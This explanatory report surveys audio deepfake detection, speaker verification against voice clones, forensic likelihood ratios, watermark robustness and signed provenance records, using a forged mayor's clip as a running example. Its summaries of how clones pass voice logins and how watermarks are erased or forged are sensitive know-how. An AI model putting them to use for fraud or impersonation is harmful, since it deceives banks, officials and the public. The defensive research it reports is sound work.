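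The leaderboard probably overstates how well commercial detectors would do on the mayor's clip. Its genuine speech comes from three public collections of people reading aloud. Speech researchers use these collections so often that some detectors may have been trained on the same recordings. Companies now run the test on their own computers, send in their answers and see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos itself ran the tests of Hive and Reality Defender, and those figures may not reflect the two companies' latest products. Reality Defender's detector gave no verdict on 17% of the clips, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

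*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors identify political deepfakes, using 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The best academic and government detectors had AUCs of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Paid tools generally did better, but also struggled. The study left out audio, so it is only indirect evidence about fake voices, but it is consistent with what Chandra and colleagues found with audio.

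### Attempts to make detectors generalise

A detector generalises if it works on voices and recordings unlike those in its training set. Researchers have tried to improve this by choosing better features, training on harder examples, and using a general-purpose model to compare recordings.

To find the most useful layers of XLS-R, Beheshti and colleagues trained a small classifier on each of the 24 layers, tested it on six datasets, and kept layers 6, 7, 17 and 19. With the first two and last two layers instead, the detector still had an EER of only 0.39% on the development part of ASVspoof 2019, but averaged 25% on five other datasets, compared with 4.8% for the selected layers. Swapping one of the selected layers for a near neighbour made little difference, so the general region matters more than the exact layer. The researchers chose the layers using the same datasets on which they later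 reported results, which may make the detector look slightly better than it is. However, the ranking of layers was fairly stable when they left out one dataset at a time.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, made their training examples harder by running genuine recordings through software that takes speech apart and rebuilds it. The detector has to learn to flag the rebuilt recordings, which sound the same as the originals but contain traces of the rebuilding. Together with features from several layers and a new training objective, this cut the average equal error rate (EER) on five datasets from 15.8% to 8.2%.

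The hard examples account for only part of the improvement. On their own, they lowered the average EER to 12.2% but left the EER on In-the-Wild at about 18%. That figure fell to 10.7% once the researchers added features from several layers, and to 9.2% with the new objective. Some kinds of rebuilding made the detector worse. On CodecFake, a set of fakes made with neural codecs, the best version still had an EER of 20%. The training also teaches the detector to flag real people's speech after a neural codec has processed it, which could cause false alarms if phone services adopt such codecs.

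Chou and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an audio language model (a chatbot that accepts sound as input). They gave it a library of 1,000 clips, half from an old benchmark and half from the dataset under test. For each clip, the model listed evidence that it was real and evidence that it was fake. It was then given the answer and identified which evidence had been misleading. To judge a new clip, the system retrieves ten similar ones from the library, five real and five fake, and the model compares the new clip with them. A conventional detector handles clips that resemble studio recordings.

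Accuracy was higher than with the conventional detector alone on two datasets, rising from 69% to 78% on In-the-Wild and from 50% to 67% on SpoofCeleb. But it reached 55% on Deepfake-Eval-2024 and fell from 80% to 59% on one studio dataset. The language model also had an advantage in this comparison because it could use 500 labelled examples from each target dataset. Newer models may do better.

An advantage of this method is that the model gives reasons for its verdict, but the reasons can be wrong. In one case, it labeled a fake recording as real and gave a natural breath at the start as the reason. When the researchers asked for evidence on both sides, it could list the same glitch as a sign of both a real recording and a fake one.

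Even with these methods, detectors still need to be tested on varied audio. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 datasets of fake audio and found that existing benchmarks used only a narrow selection of them. When they tested one popular detector more widely, its performance varied notably with the recording conditions and the type of fake.

### Other languages and poor recordings

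A detector that is right 89% of the time overall may be much less reliable for some people's recordings. Chandra and colleagues found that the open detectors they had retrained were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English and about 8% less accurate with background noise. Music lowered accuracy by about 18%, largely because the detectors missed more fakes. These detectors had trained on part of the same multilingual collection, so a detector trained only on English might do worse on other languages.

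The organisation behind *TRIED* has seen the same problems in real cases through its rapid response service, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with specialists in detecting fakes. The paper by anlen and Wojciak describes a recording, supposedly of Georgia's president, in which loud music hid the evidence that specialists needed. In an alleged phone call between an Indian politician and an influencer, people talking over each other made analysis difficult. Detectors also gave inconclusive results for a supposed walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war, because radio sound differs so much from their training data. The specialists were more confident in their results for a clip said to be of Russia's president, which had one speaker and no background noise.

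Training data is also thin for many languages, accents and local public figures. Newsrooms in poorer countries may therefore get the least reliable results, and they often have less money for a second opinion. Even in English, the evidence on telephone calls is incomplete. Podonos has made versions of its test that imitate landlines, mobile networks and internet calls, but it had published no results for them by the end of October 2026. Those results would be more relevant to a bank, or to the city treasurer, than the scores for clean clips.

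### One score for a mixed recording

A single score can also hide a fake that is only partly synthetic. Take the partial spoof of the mayor's announcement, in which only the word "Alder" is synthetic. If the announcement lasts 20 seconds and that word lasts one, 95% of the frames are genuine. Suppose that a detector gives each genuine frame a score of 0.1 and each synthetic frame a score of 0.9. The plain average is:

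$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the fake recording easily passes as genuine. A detector trained to give more weight to suspicious frames could do better, but only if its training data included similar fakes.

Another option is to score short segments separately. This also shows the analyst where to listen, but it creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine four-second segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 23% of genuine 20-second recordings and 54% of genuine one-minute recordings.

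Background sound raises a further problem, because software can now generate traffic, crowds or rain as well as voices. A forger could put a cloned voice over real street noise to make it more believable, or add synthetic sirens to a genuine recording of a mayor so that a calm statement seems to come from the scene of a disaster. For *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that covers all eight combinations of real, synthetic or missing speech with real, synthetic or missing background, excluding complete silence. The table shows how often their detector, TruMix, identified each one correctly.

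| | No background | Real background | Synthetic background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real speech** | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| **Synthetic speech** | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| **No speech** | – | 89% | 95% |

TruMix estimates which parts of the sound are speech and which are background, but it also analyses the original mixture. This matters because separating the two can make detection less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues separated the voice from the background and ran the best of ten existing detectors on each, its EER rose from 17% to 32%. They suggest that separation removes some of the faint traces of synthesis and adds traces of its own.

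They also report that the lowest EER among the ten detectors was 11% on speech alone but 28% on recordings with a background. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts genuine speech over a synthetic background as fake, although these detectors look for fake voices. A simpler test required detectors to distinguish entirely real recordings from those in which both the speech and the background were synthetic. The best existing detector had an EER of 17% and TruMix 7%, though TruMix had the advantage of training on the same dataset.

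Even correct labels for both the speech and the background sound wouldn't expose every misleading recording. If someone laid a genuine recording of a riot under a genuine speech by the mayor, TruMix should label both real. Zheng and colleagues say that detecting such combinations and checking whether the words are true are both outside TruMix's scope.

### How much a flag is worth

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose a messaging service checks 10,000 clips, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector misclassifies 5% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine clips. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If both error rates were 30%, it would flag 70 fakes and 2,970 genuine clips, and only about 2% of its flags would be right.

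In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clips that are synthetic, the share of flags that are right is:

$$\frac{\pi(1-M)}{\pi(1-M) + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table gives the result for several error rates, assuming that false alarms and misses are equally common.

| Error rate | If 1% of clips are synthetic | If 50% of clips are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 16% | 95% |
| 30% | 2% | 70% |

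A detector's usefulness depends on what share of the recordings it checks are fake. It can help fact-checkers because they usually receive clips that someone already suspects, and perhaps half of those are fake. Fake voices are much rarer in phone calls, so a network that blocked every flagged call would mostly block real people.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 5% errors, a fully independent detector would also flag about 90 of the 95 fakes but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so nearly four-fifths of the clips flagged twice would be synthetic. Real detectors often share training data and even the same underlying speech model, so their agreement is usually weaker evidence than in this example.

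A clip that passes can still be fake. In the same example, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged clips are fake, but that is mostly because fakes are rare to begin with. If half of the clips were synthetic, one unflagged clip in twenty would be fake. Showing that a recording is genuine is also harder than pointing to a trace of synthesis. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. WITNESS's specialists concluded that the video was authentic but had difficulty producing evidence of this.

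## How a speaker's identity is established

A perfect detector could show the city treasurer that a caller was human, but not who the caller was. Banks, smart speakers and forensic laboratories identify who is talking by comparing the voice with recordings known to come from a particular person. This check is good at telling people apart but much worse at rejecting cloned voices.

### How software compares two voices

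Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, divides automatic speaker verification into two phases, enrolment and verification. At enrolment, a speaker, for example a mayor, records some speech, and a neural network turns it into a speaker embedding, as in voice cloning. At verification, when a caller claims to be the mayor, the network makes an embedding of the caller's speech. The software scores how similar the two embeddings are and accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold.

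A low threshold accepts too many strangers, while a high one rejects the real mayor when they have a sore throat or the line is bad. Developers usually choose a compromise by testing recordings of real people, so the threshold reflects how closely a stranger's voice tends to resemble the mayor's, which is a poor guide to how closely a clone will. *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), the plan for a research competition, gives a standard verifier's equal error rate (EER) as 0.83% when the impostors were other people speaking naturally, but 29.3% when they were spoofs.

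Searching a long list of voices is riskier than checking one claimed identity. Suppose that software wrongly matches one pair of different people in a thousand. If an investigator compares an anonymous clip with 1,000 politicians, none of whom is the speaker, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this kind of search on a collection of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general-purpose network trained on English speech, the software wrongly matched about half of the clones of people outside the collection to an actor in it. At the same threshold, it missed 32% of the clones that one voice-conversion tool made of actors in the collection. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false matches but missed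 more clones. A network trained on Japanese voice actors cut the rate of false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Voice actors are an unusually hard case, because trained voices resemble one another and each actor performs in many styles.

### Clones against voice logins

Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then tested the clones on a speaker verification system whose threshold should accept only one stranger in 10,000.

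| Cloning tool | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (text-to-speech) | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS (text-to-speech) | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the clones often resembled the speaker slightly less than a real recording would, but far more than a stranger's voice would. The verifier accepted clones from even the least successful tool over 4,000 times as often as it should accept a stranger. It was a standard research model that Hong and colleagues had trained themselves, although the paper's abstract describes the verifiers as commercial. A bank's system might do better, especially if it also checks for synthetic speech.

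In 2023 a Guardian Australia reporter trained a cloning system on four minutes of speech and used it to get past the voice check in use on Australian government accounts, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. The agency said on its website that the check included liveness detection, which is meant to confirm that a live person is speaking. The reporter did not reveal how many attempts it took.

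Smart speakers resisted clones better in a small test. In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues studied Apple's HomePod, Amazon's Alexa and Google Home in a quiet living room. In one set of trials, they played two cloned voices 50 times each and reported two wrong identifications for one clone and one for the other, though their percentages imply slightly fewer. The clones came from a free model, so a better model might have succeeded more often.

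The same researchers found a simpler attack. All three devices checked only the voice that said the activation phrase, such as "Hey Google", so anyone could give the command that followed once the owner had said it. Alexa also placed an order before anyone had registered a voice.

### The forensic likelihood ratio

A login has to accept or reject a caller, whereas a forensic examiner reports how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio (LR):

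$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{same speaker})}{P(E \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

$E$ is the evidence from comparing the disputed recording with a known one, such as a similarity score, and $P$ is the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. A likelihood ratio (LR) above 1 supports the hypothesis that the recordings have the same speaker, and an LR below 1 supports the hypothesis that they have different speakers.

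An LR of 25 does not mean that there is a 96% chance the mayor was speaking. The court has to combine it with everything else it knows:

$$\text{odds after the comparison} = \text{LR} \times \text{odds before it}$$

Suppose the odds that the mayor made a threatening call are 1 to 50, based on the other evidence. A likelihood ratio of 25 raises them to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three.

Neither hypothesis specifies that the speech is human. If software read a forger's text in the mayor's voice, neither the mayor nor anybody else spoke the words, so strictly both hypotheses are false. The calculation still produces a number, and a good clone can make it high.

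### Two examiners at work

Malinka and colleagues studied how professional examiners handle cloned voices. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this kind of speaker comparison, and two of them took part. For each of nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures, the researchers used one genuine recording, two complete clones and two partial spoofs, in which one of the four sentences was synthetic. They made the fakes with YourTTS, an older system, and ElevenLabs, a commercial one, giving each about three minutes of the person's speech.

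Both examiners first listened without their forensic tools and labelled every sentence genuine or synthetic. In the complete clones, they caught 94% of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84% in Czech, but only 65% of the ElevenLabs sentences in English and 63% in Czech. They work in Czech, so an unfamiliar language can't be the main reason they missed the commercial ElevenLabs clones. They still caught about twice the share of English ElevenLabs sentences that ordinary listeners did.

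The two examiners differed sharply, which the combined figures do not show. In Czech, Examiner A recognised all 16 sentences from the genuine recordings but identified only 4 of the 16 in the complete ElevenLabs clones as synthetic. Examiner B caught all 16 cloned sentences but also labelled 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic, so B's perfect score on the clones is weak evidence that B could hear the difference. Both seem to have known how unsure they were, since they were not highly certain of any of their 46 wrong answers in Czech.

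Examiner A then compared each of the 20 Czech recordings with a separate genuine recording of the same person, much as in a real case. The examiner listened to the recordings, measured pitch and ran their usual software, which calculates an LR from embeddings. The examiner knew that the set included complete and partial fakes and had been told to consider synthesis, but did not know which recordings were which. The table shows the results, with four recordings in each row.

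| Recording | LR | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 of 4 |
| YourTTS, complete clone | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, complete clone | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 of 4 |
| YourTTS, one sentence | 215 in one case | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 of 4 |

The YourTTS clones failed the speaker comparison because they were poor likenesses. Three of the four complete ElevenLabs clones scored within the range of the genuine recordings, and A flagged only the one with a likelihood ratio of 4.6. The clone that scored 32.7 had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the genuine reference, which was a clue that it was fake. But people's pitch varies with mood and setting, so this difference alone would not have proved much.

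Partial spoofs scored highly because the software calculated one likelihood ratio (LR) for the whole recording, three-quarters of which was the person's real voice. Listening sometimes made up for this. A noticed something odd between 13 and 17 seconds in the YourTTS recording with an LR of 215, and flagged the recording despite the high score.

The study was small, and the researchers had to sort A's free-form conclusions into "flagged" and "not flagged", even though leaving a recording unflagged is not the same as declaring it human. The artificial test probably helped A, because an examiner in an ordinary case may have no reason to think of cloning. However, a real case may also offer clues, such as a suspicious file history or a suspect's alibi.

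Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the speaker's identity and the recording's origin as separate conclusions. A laboratory should use a deepfake detector only after testing it on material similar to the disputed recording in language, channel and noise level. If it can't do this testing, it should report the origin as inconclusive. The advice is sensible, but the study did not test whether following it would have caught the two clones.

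Using more reference recordings of a speaker may not make a voice comparison safer. For *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?* (2026), Roegner, Werner and Braun made 60 clones of one German speaker and compared them with his real voice in a commercial forensic program. When they used one genuine recording at a time, the program correctly rejected all the comparisons with ElevenLabs clones and 90% of those with clones from Zonos, an open model. When they combined four genuine recordings into a single reference, it rejected only half of the ElevenLabs clones and none of the Zonos ones. Combining recordings may average out the small differences that gave the clones away. The results come from unfinished work on one man's voice.

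### Combining the speaker and origin checks

Spoofing-aware verification accepts a caller only if the voice matches and the speech seems to be human. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition in which a conventional verifier had an equal error rate of 23.83% on a mixture of genuine speakers, human impostors and spoofs. The best of 23 teams reduced it to 0.13%.

Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, combine the two checks by multiplying their scores:

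$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c}} \times p$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the caller and the enrolled speaker, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the speech is human. If the real mayor calls with $c = 0.7$ and $p = 0.99$, the combined score is 0.66. A stranger with $c = 0$ and the same $p$ gets 0.50, and a clone of the mayor's voice with $c = 0.7$ but $p = 0.02$ gets 0.01. A threshold of 0.6 would admit only the mayor.

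The system's equal error rate (EER) was 3.24% on SpoofCeleb. The origin check alone had an EER of 0.03% there, so most of the remaining mistakes must have involved confusing one human with another. On the harder ASVspoof 5, the combined EER was 5.23%, and the origin check's EER ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%, depending on how the attackers had made the fakes. The researchers had trained the system with the same seven audio codecs used in this test, which a bank facing an unknown forger could not do.

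A single combined score doesn't show why a caller failed. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, keep three possibilities separate: the right person, another person and a spoof. They then calculate an LR that allows for spoofing:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{right person})}{(1-w)\,P(E \mid \text{another person}) + w\,P(E \mid \text{spoof})}$$

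The weight $w$ is the expected share of spoofs among all the impostors. Suppose that a voice match is 30 times more probable if the mayor is speaking than if another person is, but equally probable if the speech is a perfect clone. Ignoring clones gives an LR of 30. If one impostor in ten uses a clone, so that $w$ is 0.1, the LR falls to:

$$\frac{1}{0.9 \times \frac{1}{30} + 0.1} \approx 7.7$$

No voice match, however close, can raise the LR above $1/w$, which is 10 here. Only evidence that distinguishes human speech from synthetic speech can do that, so better speaker comparison won't solve the problem of cloning. A court would also have to choose a value for $w$, and nobody knows what it should be in a particular case.

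Tan and colleagues scored each system on its mistakes, counting some kinds as more serious than others. Their method roughly halved the error score on SpoofCeleb compared with an earlier system, from 0.24 to 0.13, but brought no improvement on ASVspoof 5.

### Detectors for one person

Defenders can use the mayor's public recordings as well as forgers can. A person-specific detector learns how one person talks, then checks a recording for departures from that pattern. In *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025) divide speech into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and compare each one in a disputed clip with the person's usual version. They report that their method is about as accurate as earlier person-specific methods, but more robust and clearer about which sounds are suspicious.

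*Profiling the Voice* (2026) develops the idea with a statistical model of each phoneme, built only from genuine speech. The 12 phonemes that the person pronounces most consistently make up 80% of the detector's final score, and the overall likeness of the voice makes up the other 20%. For the bridge clip, an analyst could see whether the suspicion came from a particular sound, such as the "d" in "Alder", or from the recording as a whole.

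The method had an equal error rate (EER) of 11.37% on ten Chinese public figures and 7.24% on a set of English-speaking ones. The best general detectors in the paper's main comparison had EERs of about 42% and 40%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the personal profile, because the new method starts from a stronger speech model that others had already trained on deepfakes. The same model without the profile had EERs of 21% and 14%, so the profile roughly halved the errors. That is still a large gain, but an 11% error rate is too high to settle who said something.

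An ordinary speaker verifier can sometimes expose clones. Gerstner tested one that had not been trained on synthetic speech and found that it separated real recordings of 46 people from fakes with an AUC of 0.98. This is compatible with the high acceptance rates in the login test, because clones can score lower than real recordings and still pass. A login threshold low enough to accept the mayor when a real recording scores poorly may also accept a clone.

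### Authorised clones

Speaker checks are harder to interpret when people use clones of their own voices. Suppose the mayor has a cold and makes a call through voice-conversion software that restores the mayor's usual sound. The origin check should find synthetic speech, and the speaker check should find the mayor's voice. Neither result shows whether the caller is the mayor or a fraudster using the same software.

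Gerstner, who works at the US National Security Agency, proposes identifying the clone's "driver", the person whose speech the software converts. The driver's timing and manner carry over to the clone and may reveal who the driver is. To test this, Gerstner took video-call recordings of 46 people and converted each person's speech into their own voice and into the other 45 voices. This produced 1,899 files in which the voice was the driver's own and 74,331 in which it was someone else's.

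An ordinary verifier enrolled on people speaking through clones of their own voices mostly matched the sound of the voice, so it accepted other people speaking through the same clones. Gerstner then retrained it on 40 people to group recordings by driver, the person speaking through the clone, and found promising results on the other six. Six people are too few to show that the method would work for a city's staff, let alone a bank's customers. The method also requires someone to have spoken the words. If the mayor types an announcement and text-to-speech software reads it out, there is no driver's speech to recognise.

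Identifying the driver would not show whether the mayor consented either. The mayor might authorise a press officer to record announcements in the mayor's cloned voice, so the driver would be somebody else but the words would be approved. Or an aide might leak a rehearsal that the mayor recorded through the clone and never meant to release. The relevant evidence in both cases is a contract, an email or the mayor's own account. Kato describes a further complication, in which a company clones one actor's voice with permission and the result happens to resemble another actor's. A match with the second actor's voice would look like evidence of theft, although nobody had copied it.

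### Checks that don't depend on the sound

The treasurer can avoid most of these difficulties by following Hany Farid's advice to hang up and call back. A forger who can imitate the mayor's voice, and even make the mayor's number appear on the screen, still can't normally answer the mayor's phone. The treasurer must take the number from the city's own records, because a number given by the caller may lead back to the forger. Calling back also exposes impressionists and spliced recordings. It fails if the forger controls the mayor's phone, and a careful forger will call when the mayor can't answer, such as during a flight.

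A treasurer who can't call the mayor back to confirm a request can ask a question that only the mayor is likely to be able to answer. What the two disagreed about after Tuesday's budget meeting is a better choice than the name of the mayor's dog, which may be on social media. An agreed code word is simpler, but the treasurer should ask for it rather than say it, since an impostor who hears it can use it on the next call. Both checks test what the caller knows, so they can fail if a forger has been reading the mayor's email.

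Machines can use a second check in the same way. When Apple's HomePod doesn't recognise the voice of someone trying to send a text message, it can request a face scan or passcode on the owner's iPhone. This helps an owner who is hoarse, but it doesn't stop a cloned voice that the HomePod accepts as the owner's. To stop clones, a system has to require the second check even when the voice matches. Hong and colleagues likewise recommend that voice logins require other proof of identity.

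Reporters can ask the person apparently speaking in a public clip whether the words are theirs. An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial, because few people falsely admit to something embarrassing. A denial needs support from people who were present, a diary that places the person elsewhere, or the original recording.

### Recordings in court

Courts also rely on evidence from outside the recording. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can identify it without being an expert. This standard is easy for a good clone to meet, but meeting it only allows the jury to hear the recording. The other side can still argue that it is fake.

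Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, think that this system can survive even fakes that no test can distinguish from real recordings. They criticise proposals that rely on expert detection for assuming that every fake will contain some flaw. Courts have long dealt with witnesses who lie and photographs that mislead. They see the main protection as an adversarial process in which each side can question the other's evidence and point to circumstances that make it more or less reliable. In a case about the bridge contractor's bribe, lawyers could trace the file's history and ask whether the mayor and the contractor had met that day.

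The argument is persuasive when both sides are well prepared, but less so when the defendant's lawyer has little time or money to trace a file or hire an expert. If Examiner A's conclusions on the two unflagged ElevenLabs clones had gone to such a trial, the jury would have heard that the voice matched, and would have heard about cloning only if the defence raised it.

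## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Lawyers usually trace a file's history after somebody has challenged the recording, but the people who make recordings can prepare evidence in advance. An audio watermark is a signal that a speech generator hides in the sound for a matching decoder to find later. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states who made or edited it, when and how. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) write in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that such methods replace the question "does it look fake?" with "where did this come from?" These methods don't rely on flaws in the voice, so they can keep working as cloning improves. But they only work if somebody marks or signs the recording, which a forger has no reason to do.

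### Hiding a signal in the bridge clip

Suppose a prankster makes the bridge clip with a commercial service that watermarks all its speech. The service first generates the mayor's voice as usual. A second network then adds a faint signal:

$$x_w = x + \delta(x, m)$$

Here $x$ is the synthetic speech, $m$ is a short message and $\delta$ is the added signal, which should be too faint to hear. In many research systems the message has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different messages, enough to identify a service or a version of its software. The prankster downloads the watermarked speech, $x_w$.

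A reporter can later run the clip through the matching decoder, which estimates whether a watermark is present and what each bit of the message is. The decoder may detect a damaged watermark but fail to read its message. Developers train the encoder and decoder together, penalising audible changes and testing whether the decoder can still recover the message after software has filtered the clip or added noise.

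A false match can be very unlikely. The decoder for WavMark, a well-known watermarking system, looks for a fixed 16-bit pattern. If the bits it read from an unmarked clip were random, they would match about once in 65,536 attempts.

Developers can also place the watermark deeper in the generator. The method in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) slightly shifts the generator's probabilities for picking speech tokens. Its detector turns the finished audio back into tokens and looks for the effect.

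### What survives on the way to the listener

Messaging apps may have compressed the clip several times by the time it reaches a driver. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) tested three watermarks on 2,000 short speech clips. AudioSeal and WavMark alter the sound wave directly. The researchers' own method, DeltaMark, alters a neural codec's internal description of the sound, which the codec then turns back into audio. The table shows how often each decoder found its watermark.

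| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 at a low bitrate | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Neural codec, one pass | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Same codec, two passes | 88.4% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Same codec, four passes | 11.2% | 0% | 89.3% |
| A different, harsher neural codec | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

Neural codecs were therefore a much larger problem than ordinary compression. DeltaMark did best partly because it was built around the codec used in most of these tests. Its speech quality was lower, at 3.32 on an automatic measure compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal, though much of the loss came from the codec and not the watermark. With added noise, its decoder also wrongly found a watermark in 15.1% of unmarked clips.

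Detecting the watermark was also easier than reading it. After four passes, DeltaMark's decoder recovered the whole message from only 24.6% of the clips. An investigator would often learn that a clip carried a watermark but be unable to read the message.

In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) explain that neural codecs do so much damage because they save space by discarding details listeners can't hear, which is where a watermark has to sit. The researchers, who work at Sony, tested four watermarks against 20 kinds of distortion and found neural codecs the hardest to survive, even for watermarks trained to withstand them. They expect codecs to defeat watermarks if both technologies keep improving.

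Newer designs put the watermark into features that codecs need to keep. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads its watermark across all eight layers of a codec's tokens. Its detection score runs from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1. Across six tests with neural codecs, NeuMark averaged 0.88, compared with 0.70 for AudioSeal and 0.51 for WavMark. But on the codec that compressed speech most severely, NeuMark scored 0.50 and no rival scored above 0.62. The expectation at Sony may therefore be too pessimistic for moderate compression, but nobody has refuted it for extreme compression.

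The watermark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* also withstands codecs well. After the audio had passed through an unfamiliar codec eight times, the detector still found more than half of the watermarks in 12 of 14 combinations of speech model and codec. Its weakness is cropping, which matters because people may trim a clip before they forward it.

Re-recording is harder to judge from these tests. If a neighbour plays the bridge clip aloud and records it on another phone, the copy picks up room echo, background noise and the limitations of the loudspeaker and microphone. Özer and colleagues simulated some of these effects one at a time, but a real second recording would combine them. With clearly audible background noise, each of the four decoders recovered the complete message from at least 93% of recordings. Strong echo cut this to between 22% and 73%. The test recordings included music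 and environmental sounds as well as speech.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a real-time smartphone system for live calls. Its detection accuracy averaged 97%, ranging from 95% in a home to 100% in a laboratory. That is promising, but a phone company handling millions of calls would need to know how many of the errors were false alarms.

### Erased and forged watermarks

A forger may also attack a watermark deliberately. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) cites research in which voice conversion reduced recovery of the watermark's hidden message to chance for five watermarking systems, even when speakers' recordings were converted into their own voices. It also cites attacks that replaced a legitimate watermark with a forged one nearly every time.

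A forged watermark can discredit a real recording. If the mayor's allies could add a speech generator's watermark to a copy of the genuine recording of the mayor accepting a bribe, they could present the watermark as proof that the recording was synthetic. A watermark offered as evidence therefore needs protection against forgery. *KeyBound* (2026) proposes tying a watermark both to a secret key and to the particular recording. In the developers' own tests, the message was unreadable without the key, and the decoder rejected watermarks copied from one recording to another.

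Watermarks can interfere with deepfake detectors too. *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that adding a watermark changed some detectors' results, from real to fake or from fake to real. A detector trained on many watermarked fakes could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the speech, just as other detectors have learned to rely on a pause at the start of a clip.

### Which generators add a watermark

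Google DeepMind's SynthID is probably the most widely adopted commercial system. ElevenLabs embeds it in its audio, according to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that supported audio from the company's tools has included SynthID since 31 July 2026, and that its public checking tool now accepts audio files. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use and that covers Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA, with Apple to follow.

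Fletcher says that the SynthID watermark survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to another file type. Surviving changes of speed would be impressive, since they made detection of AudioSeal and WavMark little better than guessing in tests by Wu and colleagues. But none of the comparisons by Wu, Özer and Brulec and their colleagues included SynthID, so the claim relies on the word of a company that uses it.

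Some open models add watermarks as well. Chatterbox, a free generator from Resemble AI, puts one called PerTh in every clip. But anyone running an open model on their own computer can usually change the code to remove the watermark, so it mostly identifies clips from users who weren't trying to hide where the audio came from.

### Signing the mayor's announcement

A signed record is more useful to honest speakers, who want people to recognise their recordings. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. It calls its records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists MP3, WAV and AIFF among the supported audio formats.

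Suppose the mayor really does record the bridge announcement, and the press office prepares it in an editing program that supports the standard. The program lists statements about the file, such as when somebody created it, which edits followed and whether AI was involved. It then calculates a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number that depends on every part of the audio, and signs the whole record:

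$$h = H(\text{audio}) \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{k}(\text{statements}, h)$$

$H$ is the hash function and $k$ is a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A common choice for $H$ is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, and finding a different recording with the same hash is practically impossible. The program attaches the statements, the hash $h$ and the signature $\sigma$ to the file.

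A driver who receives the file can upload it to a free checking website. The site recalculates the audio's hash and compares it with $h$, then uses the signer's public key to check $\sigma$. If a prankster has replaced one word with a synthetic "Alder", the hashes differ and the check fails, however good the clone is. Changing $h$ to match would invalidate the signature, and the prankster can't make a new one without the private key.

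The prankster could instead sign the altered clip with a different key. The check would then return "valid", which means only that nobody has changed the file since that signature. The better result, "trusted", also requires the signer to be on C2PA's list.

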